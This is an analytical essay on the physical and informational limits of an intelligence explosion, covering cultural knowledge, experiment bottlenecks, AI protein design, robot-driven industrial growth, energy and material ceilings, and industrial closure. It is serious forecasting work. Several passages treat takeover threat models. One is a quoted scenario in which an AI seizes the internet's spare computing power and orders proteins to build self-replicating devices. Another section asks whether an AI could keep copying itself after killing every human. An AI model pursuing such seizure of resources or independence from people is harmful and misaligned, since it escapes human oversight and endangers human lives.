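Individuals also can't learn everything their society knows. César Hidalgo argues in *Why Information Grows* (2015) that a person can hold only a limited amount of know-how, because acquiring it takes years of practice, usually alongside people who already have it. He calls this maximum a "personbyte". Anything that takes more than one personbyte to make requires several people who each know a part and can work together. If a jet engine took 5,000 personbytes, even a genius couldn't learn to build one alone, and 5,000 strangers with the right know-how couldn't build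 one until they had learned to work together. Hidalgo uses this limit to explain why complex industries are hard to move to a new country.

Foragers divide up knowledge too. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a "network memory" that spreads the burden of knowledge across many people.

The personbyte reflects the limits of human memory and lifespan, so a machine could have a much higher limit. If one AI system could hold 1,000 personbytes, five such systems might hold all the know-how for the jet engine, but they would still have to acquire it.

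### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet used the same dependence on other people and their tools to argue against runaway self-improvement. He wrote that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up without reading and with few mental challenges, and that even today people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve anything in proportion to them. He concluded that a person's surroundings limit what they can do more than their brain does. In his view, civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and such an AI will be no more able than a person to build a better one by itself.

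Chollet also argued that recursive self-improvement is already common and doesn't explode. Science produces better instruments and computers, which speed up science. But when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he cited a survey in which experts rated the importance of past discoveries. The ratings showed no acceleration in scientific progress over more than a century, although resources for science had grown exponentially.

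Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He argued that differences between people are a poor guide to what a machine could do, because all people have nearly the same kind of brain, just as someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would never have predicted a Moon landing. He accepted that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but pointed out that this doesn't show it needs a lot, or that acquiring it takes decades.

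Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 taught itself Go in three days without any human games. It became far stronger than the best human players, surpassing centuries of accumulated human knowledge. He asked why a more general system could not do the same for scientific reasoning. He also argued that human brains combine inefficiently, citing a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online.

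Neither example shows that an agent can do without knowledge. AlphaGo Zero could generate its own training games, as AlphaZero did in chess, but a chemist cannot learn from self-play how an untested compound will affect the liver. Kasparov had studied the games of earlier masters since childhood, so his victory also depended on inherited knowledge.

Chollet's evidence about science is also weaker than it looks, because ratings of a discovery's importance have no natural unit and the number of human scientists doesn't rise automatically when science improves. Yudkowsky agreed that recent scientific progress had been roughly linear, but attributed this partly to bureaucracy and partly to human brains, since each new person has to learn everything from scratch and knowledge can't be copied from one brain to another.

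### What a machine can inherit

Chollet wrote the essay when the best-known AI systems played games or classified images. Developers have since trained language models on a large part of what people have published, so a new model and every copy of it start with much of the knowledge that Chollet thought an isolated mind would lack.

In Henrich's model, an exact copy has an $\alpha$ of zero, so no skill would decay, however few copies there were. But $\beta$ would also be zero, so copying would never produce a lucky improvement. The copies would have to improve through experiments or further training.

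According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, contact between members, accurate transmission, and a variety of ideas and practices help a population innovate. AI systems could far outdo people on the first two. If one copy of a model found a bug, it could tell a million others at once, although adding a new skill to the network itself would take another round of training. AI systems would probably do worse than people on variety, since copies of one model tend to think alike.

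Having so much knowledge in one system could also lead to discoveries that people have missed. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil made blood flow more easily, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, had unusually thick blood. Almost nobody had connected the two findings when the information scientist Don Swanson suggested in 1986 that fish oil might treat the disorder. A small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. An AI with that much knowledge might make many such connections, but someone would still have to run the trials.

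*Limits to Learning* applies research on cultural evolution to AI and concludes that data fundamentally limits intelligence in both brains and machines. Even if this is right, the limit need not be near the human level, because no person has learned more than a tiny fraction of what people have written down.

### What the library leaves out

Much of what skilled people know is tacit knowledge, which they use in practice but have not written down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. None succeeded from written descriptions alone. Every group that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one, and some groups failed even with such contact. One difficulty was that a wire in the circuit had to be short. A circuit diagram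 doesn't show the length of a wire, and a scientist could copy a working laser without realising that the length mattered.

Nobody could have learned the length of the wire from the published papers, but once somebody had identified the problem, a single sentence could describe it. Some tacit knowledge is therefore knowledge that nobody has written down yet, and an AI could acquire it by questioning experts, watching them work or running its own tests.

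Chip plants contain a great deal of such knowledge. Under Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy, engineers reproduced a successful plant in as much detail as possible, because even they could not always tell which differences would spoil the chips. An AI that had read every manual would not know either, so it would need measurements from the machines and probably many failed batches.

AI research depends less on this kind of knowledge, because a program is a complete set of instructions for a computer. The larger gap is in what companies keep secret. Anthropic removed details from METR's report to avoid speeding up its competitors, which implies that unpublished findings are valuable. A model trained only on public text would lack these findings, but a model working inside the company might not. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's AI agents progressed from suggesting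 short pieces of code to writing and editing whole files. Agents that can also read the company's experimental records could learn about failed ideas, which researchers rarely publish.

Some facts can't be looked up because nobody has discovered them yet. Before 1986, someone who had read every physics paper would have had little reason to expect that certain copper-based ceramics would conduct electricity without resistance at 35 degrees above absolute zero. Two physicists in Zurich discovered this by making the materials and testing them. A more intelligent researcher might have needed fewer tests, but would still have needed some.

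How much this slows an AI depends on the field. An AI can test a new training method entirely within a data centre, sometimes in hours, but a drug trial may take years, however clever its designers are. The objection is therefore much weaker against runaway improvement in software than against the idea that such improvement would immediately spread to medicine or manufacturing.

The threshold therefore depends on an agent's inherited knowledge and access to new observations as well as its intelligence, and more of one can partly make up for less of another. A model with full access to a leading laboratory's code, records and chips might be able to design a better successor, while a more intelligent model with only public text and a few chips could not.

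## Materials, energy and manufacturing

New medicines, power plants and machines have to be physically built and tested, so a data centre can't produce them alone, as it can better software. Whether a runaway process in AI research would quickly spread to the rest of technology depends on how much of that work greater intelligence can save.

### Thinkism and the reply to it

Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His Technium essay *Thinkism* criticizes a scenario that some believers in a sudden singularity had proposed. In this scenario, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, takes only hours to learn how to design artificial proteins, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device,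 which can build more advanced devices.

Kelly expects little to happen the day after such an AI appears. He argues that reading every existing paper would not reveal how cells age, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster mind can't speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but researchers would still have to check the simulation against real cells. Kelly accepts that AI would accelerate science but rejects the idea of instant results.

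One of his examples, that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider, goes too far. Einstein developed general relativity mostly by thinking about known facts, and it immediately explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier. Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis also came from published results. Existing data contain some undiscovered knowledge, though nobody can say how much.

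The main reply to Kelly is that a better mind needs fewer experiments and can design faster tools. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare far more earlier results with the competing hypotheses than any person could, and so design the next experiment better. Suppose a fault has 1,024 equally likely causes. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, while designing each experiment to rule out half of the remaining causes takes ten. But no researcher, however intelligent, can average fewer than ten if each experiment gives only a yes or a no. Doing better would require prior knowledge that shortens the list, or instruments that return more information.

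### Trials and rounds

The dispute is easier to settle for one technology at a time. In *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, a LessWrong post of 26 November, Quinn (2026) asks whether an AI could get a technology right at the first attempt or only after much trial and error. In the most extreme scenarios, self-replicating machines that consume the planet appear seconds after the first general AI. Quinn points out that these scenarios need an AI that "one-shots" nanotechnology, without first passing through a level of intelligence at which it would need many attempts.

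An AI observes the world through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and their bandwidth limits how fast it can learn from its mistakes. Quinn's example is that compiling a program returns detailed error messages in milliseconds, while paying someone to order a protein from a laboratory is far slower. If testing code takes a tenth of a second and testing a protein takes two weeks, an AI can learn from 12 million code tests for each protein test.

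If each attempt works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average number of attempts needed is $1/p$, and the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$1 - (1-p)^n$

Attempts that can run in parallel count as one round. A project that needs $R$ successive rounds, each lasting $t$, takes $R \times t$. Greater intelligence can reduce $R$, better instruments can reduce $t$, and more laboratories can allow more attempts per round. A drug against ageing might need only one round and still take decades to prove, unless researchers found an early sign in the blood that reliably predicted a longer life.

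MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If a field's last century of progress took 50 successive two-year rounds of research, making the same amount of progress in four years would require either shortening each round to about a month or needing far fewer rounds. That seems possible in chemistry but very hard in the study of human ageing.

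Some technologies have worked at the first attempt. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 was the first of its kind to be detonated, but its designers had spent years measuring how uranium behaves, and most of their trials had been on materials and parts. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008, even though others had been launching satellites for half a century. A machine with 20 new parts has only a 12 per cent chance of working as a whole if each part has a 90 per cent chance of working first time, and an 82 per cent chance if that figure is 99 per cent. Getting a complicated machine right at the first attempt therefore requires either extremely accurate knowledge of every part or earlier tests of the parts.

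### OpenAI's protein designs

Proteins were the first step in the scenario Kelly rejected, and in November 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could design them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence of binding to all five target proteins. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that the protein company Onava tested 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, and that 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their targets.

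At that rate, a working binder takes about nine attempts on average, and 26 designs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one. A laboratory can make all 26 in one round of work. Results varied widely between targets, however. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for the easiest target, an immune-system protein called IL-17A, and one for the hardest, TrkA. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, the average number of attempts per working binder ranged from fewer than four for IL-17A to about 64 for TrkA.

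Suppose the courier's device needed five such proteins. With one design for each, the chance that all five would bind is about one in 65,000. With 26 designs for each, or 130 in all, the chance of finding one that binds for all five proteins in a single round would be 77 per cent. So the results are strong evidence against getting such a device right at the first attempt, but they don't imply a long search for its parts. Making the parts work together would take an unknown number of further rounds.

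GPT-6.2 did far better when it started from something that already worked. When it redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 128 of 182 versions bound their target. Specialised biology models also helped in the main experiment by supplying amino-acid sequences and choosing which candidates to test, so the 10.9 per cent success rate doesn't reflect general reasoning alone.

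RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a success rate of 19 per cent in its original paper, though it was not tested directly against GPT-6.2. Its developers reported in 2023 that this was roughly a hundred times the rate of their previous method on the same targets. Better design had reduced the average number of attempts per success from around 500 to five, as expected from the reply to Kelly. But RFdiffusion had learned from protein structures that laboratories spent half a century measuring, so much of the trial and error had already taken place.

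Binding is also an early step in drug development. A useful drug must avoid binding to other proteins, stay stable, have the right effect in the body and be safe, and testing for these properties takes longer than a binding test.

### The shift from ideas to testing

Laboratory work was already holding back ordinary research in 2026. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists saved nearly seven hours a week by using AI, and that bottlenecks were moving towards physical experiments and checking. About 44 per cent of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). The survey recruited through online panels, so it may have included too many frequent users of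 AI.

These answers fit Kelly's view, but they don't show how many experiments each discovery now takes. A backlog would grow if AI produced more hypotheses, whether their quality stayed the same or improved. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once reasoning is abundant, the problem becomes choosing which candidates to test in a laboratory. An AI that chose well could reduce the number of trials, but most scientists weren't yet using AI mainly for that. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

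Scientific progress can depend as much on instruments as on ideas. Plesa (2026) explains in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* that the best current way to study a white blood cell chasing bacteria is to kill the cell and measure 20,000 variables once. Existing instruments can either track rapid changes in a living cell or measure many variables, but none does both. An AI trying to predict what the cell would do next might first have to invent a better instrument.

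### What robots could do in late 2026

AI agents have begun to run laboratory equipment themselves. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a standard that lets them control microscopes, robotic arms and liquid dispensers. Connecting such equipment usually takes specialists weeks or months, and Anthropic reports that the standard reduces this to hours or minutes.

In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues had an AI agent develop the controls and robot skills needed for a new experiment. The agent coordinated 19 robotic stages and 96 small reaction vessels to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under light. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans. The agent could save the time that engineers would have spent preparing the experiment, but the mixture still had to sit at 60°C for eight hours.

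Most automated experiments were still fairly simple. Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that they were mostly in chemistry and that work with animals was much harder. Robots in some laboratories worked around the clock, but Sisson (2026) found in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that people still had to step in when something went wrong.

Models were also beginning to design hardware. According to Keil (2026), in *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, they could design parts and circuit boards, choose components and explain how to assemble them, though not yet at a superhuman level. Keil expects turning a design into a physical object to remain the harder problem. In late 2026 robots could do a growing range of tasks in places people had set up for them, but they could not run the mines, factories and repair shops that robots depend on.

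### Three stages of an industrial explosion

If robots could do all that work, they could build more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call the resulting growth an industrial explosion and divide it into three stages.

| Stage | Estimated pace | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | A single gain of about tenfold in physical output | Gaps between average and top workers and firms |
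| Robots build robots | About a year for the first doubling, less for later ones | Factory output compared with the value of the equipment; wages compared with the price of a robot |
| Very small machines build almost anything | Doublings in days or weeks | Fruit flies and rats |

They expect this to start later than an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one, but after designing a perfect robot it would need years to build millions of them.

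In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones while an AI advised each of them and coordinated whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the output of each worker and triple the output of each firm, and that office workers switching to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying the three gains gives a twelvefold increase, which they round to tenfold. That looks generous, because the first two gains overlap (top firms do well partly because they employ top workers) and twice as many workers with the same machines rarely produce twice as much. An AI about as good as an experienced factory manager could carry out this stage without superhuman intelligence, if it could watch every worker at once.

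Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so factories that made only more factories could produce their own value in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night at twice the speed of an average labourer. It would do work worth $240,000 a year at American wages, and so pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories, and the extra cost of building them quickly, raises this to about a year. In an appendix, they put the first doublings at "a few years".

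The longer figure seems more realistic because the factory calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that manufacturers rely on, which would have to double too. A modern economy's buildings, machines and infrastructure are worth roughly three times its annual output. Even if people consumed nothing and invested everything, doubling that stock would take about three years without any gain from AI. The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, though solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two.

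The pace would increase as robots became cheaper to make. In most industries the cost halves after production has doubled between one and ten times, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings in their number. They estimate that the Earth could support about $10^{14}$ humanoid robots. Fewer than 100,000 have been built so far, so the number would have to double about 30 times. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on, all 30 take about six years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the total is ten and a half years.

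The same method gives absurd results at its fast end. If the growth rate doubled with every doubling in the number of robots, the last doubling would take less than a tenth of a second. Davidson and Hadshar instead limit the pace by comparing it with how fast animals multiply. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their population in days, while rats take about six weeks. This shows that complicated physical things can copy themselves quickly, but not that anything can build a steelworks at that speed.

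### Drexler, Smalley and machines made of molecules

The last stage rests on an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992) that machines the size of large molecules would build objects by moving other molecules into position. Small machines can work faster, since an arm a millionth the length of a human arm, moving at the same speed, finishes each movement in a millionth of the time.

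Machines that build things atom by atom would have to copy themselves to be useful, because a single machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to assemble 12 grams of carbon.

The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that such machines could never work. To control a reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to control every atom near it, and there is no room for that many "fingers", because the fingers are made of atoms too. Atoms would also stick to the fingers, which couldn't release them. Drexler replied in an exchange of letters published in 2003 that the designs had no such fingers. The machines would push whole reactive molecules together, much as enzymes and ribosomes, the protein-making machines in cells, do. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes need water and can't make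 steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that the proposed machines would be dry and mechanical.

Smalley's first objection fails against the designs Drexler actually proposed. Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that dry machines could do the same or build a wide range of products. The US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of reactions of such systems, and recommended experiments. By that assessment, nanotechnology is unlikely to work on the first attempt.

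Engineered organisms might be an easier route, since biological machinery already replicates. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests growing large amounts of tissue from fast-breeding creatures like fruit flies, then reshaping it into big working animals through a process like metamorphosis. Nobody has shown that this can be done.

### What a large physical project would need

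In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho argue that estimates based on fruit flies are weak evidence because nobody knows whether the comparison holds for AI. They find it quite plausible that automated AI research would produce systems that far surpass human experts. They are much less sure that enough brilliant AI workers could then produce nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two, as Cotra has argued. Hardly anyone has worked out how difficult those technologies are.

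One proposal is to choose a technology and define it exactly, state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimate the time and resources needed to build it. The AIs in the estimate don't have to be superintelligent. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build the technology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the debate would at least narrow to which further abilities would help.

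Engineers have sometimes made such calculations successfully. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His calculation did not predict how many rockets would fail first.

Denain and Ho know of only one public study of the kind they want, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. The system could double in weeks. Today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them. If all their output went into making more panels, their number would double in about eight months. A system that ran on its own power and doubled every four weeks would have to generate the energy used to make it in less than six weeks.

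Some projects need far more energy than anyone has now. Denain and Ho mention a plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg for settling other galaxies, which includes taking planets apart for materials. Taking Mercury apart completely against its own gravity would require at least $1.8 \times 10^{30}$ joules, which is nearly three billion years of humanity's energy use at the present rate, or about 80 minutes of the Sun's output.

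### How many doublings the energy supply allows

People use energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts, and the Sun's whole output is about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$. The number of doublings from one level to another is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio:

$\log_2\left(\frac{1.7 \times 10^{17}}{2 \times 10^{13}}\right) \approx 13 \qquad \log_2\left(\frac{3.8 \times 10^{26}}{2 \times 10^{13}}\right) \approx 44$

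| Time per doubling | Until energy use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | Until it equals the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 months | 10 months |
| 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |
| 10 years | 130 years | 440 years |
| 40 years (roughly the last actual doubling) | 520 years | 1,760 years |

These ceilings are too high to prevent a singularity in the broad sense, since a thousandfold expansion of industry takes only ten doublings. But they rule out prolonged exponential growth in energy use. Even if energy use doubled only once every ten years, it would exceed the Sun's entire output in less than five centuries.

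Growth on Earth would reach other limits first. After six doublings, people would use about 1,300 terawatts. If that came from nuclear power, nearly all of it would become extra heat, about 2.5 watts for every square metre of the planet. That is close to the net warming effect of all human emissions so far. Solar panels add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land. Panels of 20 per cent efficiency on all the world's land would supply about 5,000 terawatts, eight doublings from today's use. The $10^{14}$ robots in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate would use twice that.

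Materials could run short sooner still. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and known deposits worth mining at today's prices hold about 980 million. If copper production doubled every year, miners would exhaust those deposits in the sixth year. All deposits, including those geologists think remain undiscovered, hold an estimated 5.6 billion tonnes, which would last until the eighth year. If production doubled every ten years instead, the two amounts would last about 20 and 42 years.

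Davidson and Hadshar doubt that materials would stop an industrial explosion. Shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found new deposits, used less or switched to something else. The human body also shows that a capable machine can consist mostly of carbon, oxygen and other abundant elements. This is a good argument about how far growth could eventually go, but a weaker one about how fast. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, but factories have to change their equipment and engineers have to test the new parts. Past economies had decades to make such substitutions, while one that doubled every year would have less than ten years.

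McGrew, formerly of OpenAI, adds that even an AI that could design a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would need bulldozers to clear the ground for a bulldozer factory, InternetUA reports. Growth could still start because people already have bulldozers, but the first doublings would have to use the machines, mines and power lines that exist when the AI arrives, most of which need people to operate them.

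## Surviving without human industry, on Earth or another planet

An AI that needs people to supply its chips and electricity can't outlast them. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too, because people run the power plants.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines an AI population as self-sufficient if, with its chips, factories, power supply and robots, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. This depends on what people have built as well as on how capable AI is. For example, an AI clever enough to run a chip plant is not self-sufficient if the plant has no robots for it to control.

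Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence distinguishes AI research from AI production, which includes everything from chip plants to power stations. Cotra thinks AI is already close to being able to continue AI research without people, even if slowly, and expects it to be able to run production without them later. Software could therefore improve explosively while AI still depended on millions of human workers.

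### Closure and the last few per cent

Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that an industrial system can produce itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA study, also includes information, meaning the ability to control every process without outside help. It cites designs for space factories that could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts" because a factory needs only small amounts of them but can't make them. Microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments are typical examples.

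A factory system with 96 per cent closure by mass imports 40 kg for every tonne it builds, so one tonne of imports is enough for 25 tonnes of new factory. This saves a lot of shipping, but the imports grow with the factory. A system that builds 100 tonnes a year imports 4 tonnes, and after its output has doubled ten times it imports about 4,100 tonnes a year. The National Space Society describes a space factory of roughly that size, whose annual output of 100,000 tonnes would include 4,400 tonnes of materials and components from Earth. If shipments stopped, growth would stop once the stored imports ran out, because a robot missing only its control chip can't work.

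The last few per cent are so hard partly because they contain rare elements. Moon soil is 13 per cent iron but only 0.0014 per cent copper. A factory that extracts 93 per cent of each metal needs about 8 kg of soil for a kilogram of iron and 75 tonnes for a kilogram of copper. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated that a lunar factory could pass 90 per cent closure by processing between 2 and 14 kg of soil for each kilogram of product. Full closure would take 45 kg for a design that used only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 kg for one that used the 84 elements in their estimate for American industry.

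The other reason is that every machine added to fill a gap has parts that must also be made. If making each kind of part requires, on average, one or more new kinds of part, the list of parts never ends. If the average is 0.5, a factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 2,000. If the average is 0.9, it ends up with 10,000. The list must end somewhere, since human industry as a whole makes all its own machines. But Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

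Chips are an extreme case, since a single machine for printing the finest ones weighs about 150 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts. A human settlement could manage with crude chips or none, but an AI could not. A large language model would take eleven and a half days to produce one word on a chip that did a million operations a second, which is faster than most chips of the mid-1970s.

An AI that depended on human industry for chips might still survive for a long time on the ones it had. Suppose it had a million chips and its own solar panels, a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, and it needed at least 1,000 to keep working. It would have about 65 years to learn to make more, provided its robots and panels lasted as long.

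### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

Closure means that a system can make all its own parts. John von Neumann asked the more abstract question of whether a machine can build anything as complicated as itself. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over millions of years their descendants have become more complicated. A machine tool, however, is more complicated than the things it makes, which on its own would suggest that each generation of machines must be simpler than the last.

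Von Neumann reconciled the two observations by proposing a critical level of complexity. Machines below it can build only simpler machines, so their line dies out, but a line that starts above it can become more and more complicated. He had no good estimate of this threshold, but guessed that it was in the millions of parts for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part. In the formal version presented in *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, the ability to generate offspring usually falls from parent to descendant unless the parent starts above a threshold.

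The threshold depends on which parts the machine does not have to make itself. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Von Neumann's own machine picked ready-made parts out of a "sea" of spares, so his design left out the problem of closure.

Intelligence alone also doesn't determine whether a system is above the threshold. A bacterium weighing less than a trillionth of a gram can copy itself, so it is above the threshold in its usual surroundings. A data centre full of brilliant AI researchers but without robots is below it, because it can't build anything physical.

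### Plans for a factory on the Moon

The 1980 NASA study proposed a factory that would need no imported parts. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and spend a year unpacking itself. Each year after that, it would produce 100 tonnes of the materials it was made of, enough for one copy. Robots would mine the soil and melt some of it into paving slabs, and a roof of solar cells would supply 1.7 megawatts.

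Freitas and Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the team aimed for a factory that would supply all of its own materials, parts and energy (100 per cent closure). The seed included a seven-tonne chip plant, and the team removed many exotic elements from the design so that lunar soil could supply the rest. The team did not require full closure in information, so people on Earth might still have controlled the factory.

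The team assumed the seed's mass and replication time rather than deriving them. They chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much and partly because earlier studies had used similar figures. Their subsystem estimates added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, with a power requirement of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Nobody has built such a factory. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) notes that the lunar designs would need remote control at first and periodic supplies from Earth.

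In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose starting on the Moon with equipment that can't copy itself. About eight tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and robots would build a heavier and cruder set of machines from poor alloys. That set would build a better one, and so on for six generations. Earth would supply all the electronics at first. The lunar industry would make 90 per cent of its own electronics by the third generation, 99 per cent by the fifth and all by the sixth.

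In their model, this takes about 20 years and requires 12 tonnes of cargo from Earth, or 41 tonnes for a version that grows faster. If the lunar industry never makes its own chips, its imports grow exponentially, and within a few decades the chips alone cost too much to launch.

By the end of this process the robots would need only what Metzger and colleagues call mouse-level intelligence, the ability to improve at a task through rewards and penalties. At first, people on Earth would supply the knowledge and steer the robots. If the plan is sound, a self-sustaining industry doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

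Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough. They leave out the cost of developing the technology and assume printers at least three times as fast as those on sale at the time. With existing printers, each generation could take ten years instead of two.

### How many people a settlement needs

Estimates of the smallest self-sufficient human settlement range from dozens of people to hundreds of millions. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, compares the work that settlers on Mars would have to do with the time they would have for it. They survive if

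$\sum_i r_i / n^{\alpha_i} < 0.3125 \times 16{,}487 \approx 5{,}152$

where $n$ is the number of settlers and $r_i$ is how many hours task $i$ would take a person living alone. The exponent $\alpha_i$ measures how much a group saves by sharing the work. A year on Mars has 16,487 hours, and Salotti assumes that people can work for 31.25 per cent of them on average.

Producing metal would take a lone settler 5,640 hours a year, which is more than the time available. With an $\alpha$ of 0.6, it takes each of 110 settlers only 336 hours. Growing food is harder to share, so its $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the time per settler falls only from 940 hours to 229. Salotti finds that settlers have enough time for everything once there are 110 of them.

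The figure of 110 settlers is very sensitive to the assumptions. Salotti allows ten hours a day for sleeping, eating and washing, which leaves 58 per cent of the time. Deducting a quarter of that for children and old people should give about 44 per cent, not 31. With Salotti's listed tasks, the formula gives about 93 settlers at 44 per cent and about 250 at 31. The method therefore supports a figure in the low hundreds or slightly less, but not 110 in particular.

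*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) simulates individual settlers with different skills and personalities, who must provide air, water and food, remove waste and cope with disasters. Every settlement that started with more than 50 people still had more than ten after 28 years, which was the test of stability. The model can't be checked against a real colony, and 28 years is too short to show whether the settlers' grandchildren could keep the equipment working.

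The novelist Charles Stross instead asked how many people it takes to maintain today's technology. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes his answer of between 100 million and a billion. In an extract in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Stross estimates that civil aviation alone may need half a million specialists. Even a field with only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year, and needs teachers for them. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* reaches about 600 million by counting Americans, the people abroad who supply them, and those people's own suppliers.

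| Estimate | Number of people | What they have to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* | Above 50 always enough | More than ten people alive for 28 years |
| Salotti | 110 | Survival on Mars without computers or robots |
| Crooked Timber | About 600 million | Modern industry and steady innovation |
| Stross | 100 million to 1 billion | Present technology |

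The estimates differ mainly because they assume different levels of technology. Salotti's settlers would make iron, glass and simple vehicles, and would need centuries to develop a modern society. They would also have to make solar cells and spacesuits without computers, which Salotti assumes is possible. An AI could not run with that level of technology, so Stross's question is more relevant to a machine civilisation, although he answers it for humans.

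### When the workers are AI systems and robots

Copying trained AI systems would remove much of the need for so many people. A field with 500 experts would no longer have to train 20 a year, because one trained system could be copied as often as needed. Robots also don't need child-rearing, health care or entertainment, which take up half the working time of Salotti's 110 settlers.

The physical work would remain. Suppose that maintaining present technology takes 100 million people, and that a quarter of them do physical work for 40 hours a week. About six million robots could replace those 25 million workers if each worked as fast as one person, day and night. That is at least 60 times the number of humanoid robots ever built.

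To maintain their own fleet, the robots would also have to last long enough for the average one to do more work than it takes to build and repair it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is useless. He adds that the remaining human tasks are scattered around the world. If robots do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, a person still has to be there to do the rest.

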